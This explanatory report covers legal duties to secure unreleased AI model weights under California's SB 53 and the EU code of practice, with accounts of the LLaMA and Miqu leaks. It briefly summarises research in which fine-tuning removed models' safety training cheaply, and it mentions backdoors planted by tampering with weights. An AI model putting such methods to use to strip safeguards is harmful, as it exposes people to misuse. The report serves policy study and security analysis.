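# Security duties for unreleased AI model weights and what they ask of open-weight developers

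## What are model weights, and what does a developer hold before it publishes them?

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and developers store them as ordinary computer files. Anyone who has the files can run or alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Some companies never release the files. Others, including Meta in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China, have published the weights of some or all of their models for anyone to download, and these models are called "open-weight". Until it publishes the weights, an open-weight developer has the same kind of files to guard as a company that plans to keep its weights private. A California statute and a European code of practice, both from 2025, deal with how large developers guard these files.

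The statute is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a document on how they manage catastrophic risks. The document must cover, among other matters, the security of "unreleased model weights".

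The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and it appeared on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" for short) commits signatories to protect their most capable models against theft and unauthorised release. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the full code of practice is adequate, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

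### What the files contain

A language model is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through dozens of layers. In a typical step a layer takes an incoming list x and computes f(Wx + b), where W is a grid of numbers, b is a further list of numbers and f is a fixed function. At the far end comes a probability for every token that could follow. The entries of W and b in all the layers are the weights. (Engineers call the b terms biases, but "weights" usually covers both.)

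Training sets the weights. The training program runs a stretch of text through the model, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

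The files are large. Seventy billion weights at 16 bits each fill 140 gigabytes, and a trillion fill two terabytes. Weights alone will not run, either. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, a 2026 paper, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026)

 defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights together with the tokenizer (the table for cutting text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. These extras are small beside the weights.

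### What a copy permits

Training is the expensive part, and anyone who copies the weights gets its result. RAND (2024), an American research institute, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, someone who obtains the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The architecture is the arrangement of the layers, which an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights.

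The figure of half a cent per thousand tokens assumes that suitable machines are available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so direct misuse of them is mostly limited to well-resourced groups. It adds that such a group can alter a model and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run.

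A model is usually altered by fine-tuning, which resumes training from the existing weights on a small set of new examples. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, is also fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning can reverse it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes experiments that did this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Yang and colleagues got a similar result with roughly a hundred examples. Zhan and colleagues removed the protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service. Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't guarantee that safety training will stay in place, but it does let the developer shut the service off.

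### Why publication is final

A developer can publish a model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take files down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, considers this a real barrier to casual misusers. Motivated people can still find copies that others have stored or uploaded elsewhere. A developer can fix a hosted model for all its users, but each person who has downloaded a published model decides whether to replace their copy.

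Licences do little to change this. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and point to allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

### What is in storage before a release

In practice, a model has several sets of weights. Pre-training, the long first phase on general text, runs for weeks or months on thousands of processors, some of which fail along the way. The developer therefore saves the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. The developer also saves the data that the training program needs to resume, which is two more numbers for every weight with the usual methods. Commercial developers rarely publish either. Research groups sometimes publish checkpoints so that others can study how a model learns, as the non-profit EleutherAI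 did with its Pythia models in 2023.

The final checkpoint of pre-training is the raw, or base, model. It continues whatever text it receives, so it might respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, and it has not been trained to refuse requests. Developers differ on whether to publish it. Meta released the base version of Llama 2 along with Llama 2-Chat, while OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 without the base model.

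The developer makes the safety-trained version by training the raw model further on sample answers and on ratings of answers. Most people mean this version when they use a model's name, and nearly every commercial open release includes it.

For testing, developers build a version of the model that lacks refusals, which they do not normally publish. If a model declines every question about pathogens, testers cannot measure what someone could learn from it after removing the refusals. Tse and colleagues consider tests on deliberately altered versions necessary before an open release. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss and reported, based on its own evaluation, that the adversarially fine-tuned versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. The model could still be only slightly more or less capable than those already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release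 Risk Management* (2026) gives the larger gpt-oss model a score only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions of practical biological know-how, and other open models of the time performed comparably.

Finally, there are compressed copies, made by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values so that it takes fewer bits to store, for instance 4 instead of 16. At 4 bits, the 140-gigabyte model above shrinks to about 35 gigabytes and runs on cheaper machines, usually with some loss of quality. Nobody can recover the exact original weights from the rounded ones. Developers often publish quantised copies, and users make their own. OpenAI published gpt-oss with most of its weights already at about four bits, so the release did not include a full-precision original.

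Publishing one of these versions does not release the others. A developer may also hold a finished model for some time before publishing anything. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank behind *Beyond the Binary*, OpenAI postponed its open-weight release, citing safety concerns. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered the model through an interface. It published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. That account comes from Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote.

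### Interface, gate, open download and leak

With interface-only access, people use the model through an app or send it requests from their own programs through an API. The weight files stay on servers the developer controls, and the developer can log requests, filter answers, block accounts or withdraw the model. In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its "proprietary and unreleased" models outside OpenAI and Microsoft, and gave others access by API.

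In a gated release, the developer gives copies of the weights to approved applicants or customers. Tse and colleagues recommend considering this route because it keeps many of the benefits of openness without the full risk. Each recipient still has the whole model, though, and a contract limits what they may do with it. A developer can be in the same position before an open launch if it uses outside auditors, since a thorough audit of an open-weight model requires access to the weights.

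When a developer releases weights openly, it no longer chooses who receives them, because anyone can download the files, whatever the licence says about their use. A model is properly called "open source" only if the developer also releases more than the weights, including the training code and data. Most models called open source are only open-weight.

A leak is a release that the developer did not choose. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two: Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and Mistral's Miqu in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known case of confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025. Both statements can be true because a recipient who legitimately holds a copy can leak it by breaking an agreement, without any theft. A theft may also never lead to a leak. An intelligence service that stole a model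 would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none has occurred.

### Copying, tampering and accidental publication

Copying model weights leaves the original in place and working, so the developer has to detect the copying itself, for example as an unusual flow of data out of its network. RAND's analysis assumes that terabytes are easier to monitor than a small file, but quantisation reduces this advantage, since a 4-bit copy is a quarter of the size of a 16-bit one. Weights are still easier to guard than know-how, which according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* is spread over source code, documents and people's heads. Most staff who use a model never need to read its weights, so a developer can let them run it through software that does not allow copying.

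Tampering means changing the stored weights. Altered weights can make a model's output wrong, useless or dangerous, as the trade publication SecurityWeek warns, and a subtle change may affect the output only on particular inputs (a backdoor). If the developer publishes the altered files, everyone who downloads them receives the change, and a corrected version reaches only those who install it. A developer can detect tampering by computing a hash (a short fingerprint of the files) when training ends and checking it again before release. This check cannot detect interference during training. RAND's 2024 study covers theft and leaves out the integrity of weights, so its recommendations do not directly address tampering.

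A developer can publish weights by accident, without any adversary being involved. An employee might mark a storage folder as public, upload the test version that lacks refusals instead of the safety-trained one, or publish a week early. Developers who publish weights run this risk with every release, because the last step is uploading large files to a public site.

SB 53 describes these harms as unauthorised "modification or transfer" of weights by insiders or outsiders. The Code's security commitment, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists them as unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft.

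## How did the LLaMA and Miqu weights get out?

Meta gave copies of LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted the files on a public message board. Miqu was a model that Mistral had given to a few customers, and an employee of one of them uploaded it. No account of either leak describes a break-in.

### Meta's release to researchers

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. *Introducing LLaMA* (Meta, 2023) described four base models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights (some press reports give the third as 30 billion). Meta trained the two largest on 1.4 trillion tokens and the smallest on one trillion. Touvron, Lavril, Izacard and colleagues (2023) reported in the accompanying paper, *LLaMA*, that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the weights, and ran on a single graphics processor. A copy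 was therefore useful to people without a data centre.

Meta said it shared the models because few researchers could afford to train or run large ones, which held back work on bias, toxic output and false statements. It shared the code and the paper with everyone but released the weights only under a non-commercial research licence, although its announcement opens with the words "publicly releasing". Meta granted access to the weights case by case to academics, people affiliated with government or civil society organisations, and industry laboratories, who applied through a link in the paper. The announcement sets out no further criteria and no limit on the number of recipients. VentureBeat reported that Stanford University was one of them.

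### The torrent and the download link

A week after the announcement, a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a torrent of LLaMA. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the files to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* date the post to Friday, 3 March. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates it to Thursday, attributes it to a user called "llamanon", and mentions only the smallest and largest models. The Batch, an AI newsletter, wrote in *Runaway LLaMA* that the torrent held the entire package. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who could compare the leaked files with the copy Meta distributed, told The Verge that they matched.

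The most detailed account of the source comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, who gave an interview on 6 March and published the transcript under his username (shawwn, 2023). He said he had no part in the original upload. He started downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and found a working download link in one of the files that had already arrived. Presser concluded that Meta had sent this link to the person behind the torrent, who had included it by accident. He used it to download the models directly from Meta at 220 megabytes per second and was experimenting with them within about half an hour. That timing is plausible, because the four models have 118 billion weights in total, which at 16 bits each come to 236 gigabytes, or about 18 minutes of downloading at that speed.

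Presser then publicised the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He needed another 90 minutes to copy everything to a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge for outgoing data and to point his download script at the copy. His announcement drew more than 140,000 views. He assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models this way, though he had no count.

The link evidently worked for anyone who had it, so strangers could download the weights from Meta itself until the company noticed. Monitoring for unusual data flows would have shown traffic through a link that Meta had issued.

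Presser doubted that the leaker worked at Meta, since the company was sending links to outside researchers it had vetted. He guessed, without inside knowledge, that each approved applicant got a separate link, which would let Meta find the leaker by matching the link in the torrent against its list. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's origin, and nobody has publicly established who the leaker was.

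### Meta's response

Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak outright. In a statement to Vice for *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still believed its release strategy balanced "responsibility and openness". In Presser's account, the person behind the torrent seems to have held a valid link, which is a little different from circumventing the process. That person may have won approval honestly and then broken the terms, or may have lied on the application.

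Fortune (2023) reported on 8 March that Meta had also told the press it would not give up its open research practices. At the same time, the company tried to get the copies taken down. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero announced that Meta had requested the removal of a page offering LLaMA, on grounds of copyright infringement or unauthorised use, and invited both sides to explain themselves in public. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, warned users not to upload the weights.

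On 20 March, more than two weeks after the 4chan post, Meta (2023) sent a similar notice to the code-hosting site GitHub through an agent, OpSec Online. It concerned llama-dl, a repository under Presser's username. Other users had copied the repository, and the agent alleged that most of the copies also infringed Meta's rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The notice had no effect on the torrent, which had no single host.

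Observers disagreed about how bad the LLaMA leak was. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was "in the worst place of all", since ordinary people still had little access to it while every malicious actor who looked for it could get it. Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, worried in The Verge about trust between companies and the academics they share models with, arguing that developers will find it harder to release models if recipients ignore the terms. She also thought hardware would be the main limit on use, as most people had no machine that could run the largest version.

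### What people built on LLaMA

LLaMA was a poor chatbot as released. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a research group's ranking of chatbots, the base 13-billion-parameter model scored 2.61 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of answers to open-ended questions. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a fine-tuned model about half the size, scored 2.75. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, LLaMA scored 47.0 and the StableLM model 24.4. LLaMA had the knowledge but lacked the training to hold a conversation, which other people could add cheaply.

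Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to make Alpaca, using a method called Self-Instruct, in which an existing language model writes the training examples. According to a May 2023 copy of a Wikipedia article hosted on iiab.live, the result was on a par with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, at modest cost. Several open-source projects then continued the work with Alpaca's data. By mid-April, another derivative, Vicuna, was already the language model in LLaVA, a system that answers questions about pictures (Willison, 2023). LMSYS introduced a 33-billion-parameter version of Vicuna in June.

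It is hard to say how much of this depended on the leak. Stanford got its weights from Meta, so Alpaca would have existed anyway. Hobbyists could not get the weights that way, and Presser was looking forward to the kind of project they would build, a private assistant that runs on a home computer and reads its owner's email. In March he expected somebody to turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT within two years. Alpaca and Vicuna took weeks, and they worked on the same principle as ChatGPT, though they were not as good.

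### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair of the US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about LLaMA. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks in their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023). They argued that, given the "seemingly minimal protections" around the release, Meta should have known that the model would spread and must have anticipated the potential for abuse. They granted that open models help researchers find and fix faults, but wrote that LLaMA would now always be available to people who meant harm.

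In the senators' one direct comparison, ChatGPT refused to write a message in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and begs for money. LLaMA complied, as one would expect from a raw model. The senators cited few actual uses: people had generated Tinder profiles and automated conversations with LLaMA, and Stanford had withdrawn its public Alpaca chatbot after it gave false and troubling answers. The spam and cybercrime in the letter were predictions. In March, the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had pointed out that people had been warning of a wave of malicious use for some time, without any documented cases.

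The letter ends with nine questions, to be answered by 15 June. The first is the most relevant to how the weights got out. The senators asked whether Meta had assessed, before the release, how likely LLaMA was to reach unauthorised people and what would follow if it did. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, by what criteria, and what technical and administrative safeguards it had put in place against public distribution. Elsewhere they asked what Meta had done since the leak to track the model, including any takedown notices, whether it had changed its policies, and whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API or in a restricted environment on its own machines. Two questions were about a separate matter, the use of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp users' data for AI.

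The questions show how little anyone outside Meta knew about the vetting. Josh Hawley's Senate office wrote in its press release, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), that the vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal", on the evidence that the model had leaked within days. But one dishonest applicant would have been enough to cause the leak, even with careful vetting.

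VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a staff meeting. It also reported the reaction of Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory and did not consider the release an unacceptable risk. Manning said LLaMA's release had made little difference to the spread of language models, because LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the largest models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since published a better model, Falcon. He made this argument in June. It would have been harder to make in March, when CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public.

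### Llama 2

A week after the letter, VentureBeat relayed a report in The Information that Meta was preparing to make the next version commercially available. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter, free for research and commercial use (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, Fortune). Its largest version had 70 billion weights.

Some users credit the leak with Meta's move to an open release. A commenter in the Hugging Face discussion *Ethical issue(s)* wrote that LLaMA 2 "wouldn't exist" without the leak of its predecessor. This is a guess about Meta's motives, and Meta presented itself as a supporter of open research both before and after the leak. Enthusiasm for LLaMA derivatives probably made an open release look more attractive, but the leak was only one source of that enthusiasm. Alpaca, for example, was built on weights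 obtained through the approved route.

### Miqu appears on Hugging Face

The second leak, in January 2024, was of a model that Mistral had built from Llama 2. According to VentureBeat, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded files labelled "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face on or about 28 January, and an anonymous user, possibly the same person, linked to them on 4chan the same day. In *miqu-1-70b*, Miqu Dev described the model as the "first model in the potential series" and said it expected input in Mistral's format, but did not say where the model came from.

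The three files were 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes, and all were quantised. Even the largest used only between five and six bits per weight. The files were ready for llama.cpp, a program that many people use to run models on their own machines. The program started as a port of Meta's LLaMA, according to wolfram's *miquliz-120b-GGUF*.

Users tried to work out where Miqu came from. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized". Others suspected that Mistral had leaked the model on purpose, since the company liked to publish models with little publicity, sometimes just as a torrent. In Hugging Face's *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, a user who had tested the files noted that a setting for tracking word order was 1,000,000, whereas it is usually 10,000 in Llama 2 models. The user took this as a sign that the model was not an ordinary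 derivative of Llama 2.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, explained most of the Miqu leak on X on 31 January 2024. His post, which Dataconomy (2024) reproduced two days later, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had retrained that model from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its full computing cluster, to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Pre-training finished on the day the company released Mistral 7B, its first model, in September 2023, which may be why people often place the leak in that year. Slashdot relayed VentureBeat's report on the day of Mensch's post.

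Mensch added that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", although the company had given it to a few customers and had not published it. He may have meant that Mistral put few restrictions on those customers, but he did not explain.

### How good was Miqu?

The excitement came from users' own tests, most of them run within days on the compressed files. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, in most early tests. In some it outdid Mistral Medium, which the company offered only through its own service, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Second State passed on a more modest result from a user, in which Miqu came just behind Mistral Medium on MT-Bench.

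These figures are somewhat uncertain. Smol AI, an automated digest of AI chat groups, reported that Miqu scored 83.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model judges characters' emotions, and later reported 84.5. It put the MMLU score at 74, while the listing for *miqu-1-70b-sf*, a copy that a user had converted back to 16 bits, gives 75.49. The gaps are small and could come from different files or settings. Smol AI also reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had confirmed the results and that the model was an early version of Mistral Medium. In the post that the press quoted, Mensch confirmed where the model came from but didn't give any scores or mention Mistral Medium.

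People built on Miqu as they had on LLaMA, and the converted copy made further training easier. One user fine-tuned it into Senku and reported an EQ-Bench score of 84.89 in Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full 2.4bpw h6 exl2*. Another, wolfram, interleaved Miqu's layers with those of a second model to make a model with 120 billion weights, and warned that the new model was based on "a leaked asset" and had no licence.

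### Mistral's response and the watermark

No one reported that Mistral asked for a takedown. Mensch, its chief executive, proposed an edit to the model's description on Hugging Face, titled *Might consider attribution*. The edit placed a large picture made of block characters above the original text. The uploader accepted it, so the page's history lists Mensch as a contributor to the leaked model. Most replies expressed delight. Many commenters asked Mistral to publish the 16-bit original too, arguing that the secret was already out. One was angry at them for acting entitled to a stolen early-access model.

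In the discussion *Ethical issue(s)*, another user did ask for the files to be removed, out of respect for Mistral's contribution to open models and to avoid a bad precedent. The replies were heavily against the request, and one participant promised to upload the files again if they disappeared. The files stayed up, and miqudev's page was still online more than a year later.

It is not known whether the watermark identified anyone. A watermark is a hidden mark, either in a model's weights or in the text it produces, that lets the owner recognise the model. If every customer receives a different mark, the owner can also tell whose copy has leaked. Mensch did not say which kind Mistral had used. He knew within three days that the source was a customer's employee. He could have learned this from a customer-specific mark, but Mistral had only a few customers, so he could also have found out by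 asking, or somebody might have confessed. On the Hugging Face page, a commenter asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantising the model. Another answered that the version Mistral gave its partners was already quantised, which is consistent with Mensch's wording. Neither Mensch nor the reports named the employee or the customer.

### How the two routes compare

The LLaMA copy probably came from an individual bound by a research licence, whom Meta had approved and sent a link directly. Mistral gave permission to a corporate customer, whose employee had the model through their job, so Mistral depended on the customer to control its staff. The customer's terms are not public, and the phrase "quite openly" leaves doubt about how strict they were.

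The losses differed too. The LLaMA torrent contained the same weights that Meta was giving to researchers, so Meta had no better version of those models in reserve. Mistral lost a rounded copy but kept the full-precision weights, and by Mensch's account it had moved on to better models. This helps explain why Meta sent takedown notices and Mistral responded with a joke, although Mistral may have judged that a legal campaign would lose it more goodwill than it could gain. Both leaks happened before SB 53 and the Code, and whether those rules would have covered either one depends largely on how they treat copies held by others.

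The account of each leak's source comes mainly from one person. Presser saw the LLaMA download link but not the person who had received it. Mensch presumably knew more about the Miqu leak, but he had a commercial interest in describing the model as old and the leak as harmless overenthusiasm. It is still unclear how many people had LLaMA when it leaked, and whether Meta ever traced the link. Nobody has shown that the account that uploaded Miqu belonged to the employee Mensch blamed, who could have passed the files to someone else first.

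## Which open-weight developers do the California and EU rules cover?

Both rules cover developers mainly based on how much computation they use for training, whether or not they plan to publish the weights. California's threshold is ten times the EU's, and its rule also has a revenue test, so it covers fewer companies. Of the nine open-weight developers compared below, California probably requires only Meta and OpenAI to describe how they secure unreleased weights. The EU's security duty probably covers Meta, OpenAI and Mistral, as well as NVIDIA and Alibaba for their largest models.

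### The California test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "foundation model" as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations (individual additions, multiplications and the like). The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) or other material modification.

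A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to. Computing power that the developer intends to use counts, so the law covers a company from the start of any training run it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state.

California's duty to describe weight security falls only on a "large frontier developer", whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. Revenue from outside AI and outside California counts. A phone maker with a small AI division would easily meet the revenue threshold, while a specialist laboratory with a larger model might not.

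SB 53's definition of a model weight covers only frontier models, so coverage depends on the model as well as the company. If a large frontier developer also trains a small model for open release, its framework need not cover that model's weights.

SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight or open-source developers. It mentions the open-source community once, among the groups whose views California's Department of Technology must consider when it recommends changes to these definitions. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier draft let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions, but the final version leaves that to the legislature. The analysis also notes that SB 1047, the broader bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. SB 53 dropped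 this requirement, which critics had called a barrier to open-source development.

### Does fine-tuning someone else's model count?

The statute is unclear about whether a company that fine-tunes a downloaded open model must count the operations used in the original training run. For example, a company with $600 million in revenue might download a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, fine-tune it using a tiny fraction of that number, and not release the modified version.

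One sentence in the act suggests that a developer that modifies another developer's model must count the computing used to train the original. The total "shall include computing for the original training run" as well as for later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and the sentence does not say that the same developer must have done both. Courts must also construe the act liberally.

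However, the definition of a frontier developer suggests that fine-tuning someone else's model does not by itself make a person one. It requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and a fine-tuner has not used the power that went into the original model. The legislature's findings also say it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This is the better reading, since the alternative would turn thousands of downloaders into frontier developers. On this reading, the rule about adding up runs stops a developer from splitting its own training into stages below 10^26.

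The question is mostly theoretical while open models stay below 10^26 operations, as those in the table below do. The EU rule is clearer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as summarised in BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25. The $200 fine-tuning run that undid Llama 2-Chat's safety training used far less compute than that, so a company can make cheap modifications that matter for safety without taking on a provider's duties.

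### The EU test

The AI Act applies once a company places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Free supply also counts if it is part of a commercial activity, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A company that publishes weights for free download as part of its business is therefore supplying a model. The Act applies regardless of where the company is established, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*.

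The Act's security duty applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is in that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also place a model in the class by deciding, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do this for models below the threshold, which matters for open-weight developers because some train efficiently enough to produce strong models with modest compute. The Commission can also change the threshold. The threshold was still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, after that summer's amendments.

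A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that a model will meet it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that large training runs need computing power allocated in advance, so the provider can know the total before the run ends. The notice may therefore be due while the weights are still changing. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's exclusion of models used for research and development before they reach the market, which IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* describes.

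The provider can argue in its notice that the model should not be in the class. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that, under the guidelines, this argument has to rest on the model's capabilities and an open licence is not a ground. If the Commission designates a model, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new evidence (European Commission, *Article 52*).

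Providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is one of these models.

### The open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts open models from only some of its duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) removes the first two duties for a model under a free and open-source licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it, provided the developer also publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

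Many open-weight licences would fail this test. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

The EU AI Act's open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Even if it did, it would not remove the weight-security duty, which is in Article 55 and is not among the duties that Article 53(2) lifts. The security duty covers only models with systemic risk and is the same for open and closed developers, although the Code of Practice relaxes its own security measures for a model less capable than one already open.

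### The duty binds companies that have not signed the Code

Article 55 requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Providers can show compliance by following the Code or a harmonised European standard. Those that follow neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means", according to EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models*. A provider that refuses to sign the Code must therefore still secure its weights, but without the Code's ready-made account of what "adequate" means.

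According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a developer that has not signed the Code has to report its measures to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. It should also explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. It may receive more requests for information and for access to test its models. For signatories, the Commission says it will concentrate on whether they keep to the Code. It also promised patience with companies that need time to put the cybersecurity measures in place.

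The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Later that month the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests showed that the office expected providers to have signed the Code or complied with its three chapters some other way. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that security questions had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and copyright questions to about twenty. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients, but did not say which Chinese companies, or whether their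 questions concerned security.

### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code of practice, and listed xAI as having signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Several of the 21 publish weights, including Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, the small French laboratory Pleias, and Mistral, the best known of the European ones.

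Readers can infer little about a small laboratory's weight security from its signature on the whole code, because the Safety and Security chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts their number at 5 to 15 companies worldwide. Other providers may adopt the chapter voluntarily and name the models they will apply it to.

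Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign the EU's AI code. In July 2025 it argued that the code would hold back innovation and that Europe was going in the wrong direction on AI, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Meta objected to the code as a whole and did not single out weight security.

xAI, which has published the weights of some older Grok models, said that it supports AI safety and would sign that chapter, as The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported. It objected to other parts of the Act and the code as harmful to innovation, and to the copyright provisions in particular. On weight security it has therefore made the same commitments as Mistral.

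NVIDIA, Alibaba, Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the Commission's list. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that have not signed, but gives no reasons. A developer that believes its models fall below 10^25 operations has little reason to sign the security chapter, but that would not explain why it did not sign the other two chapters.

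### Where nine developers stand

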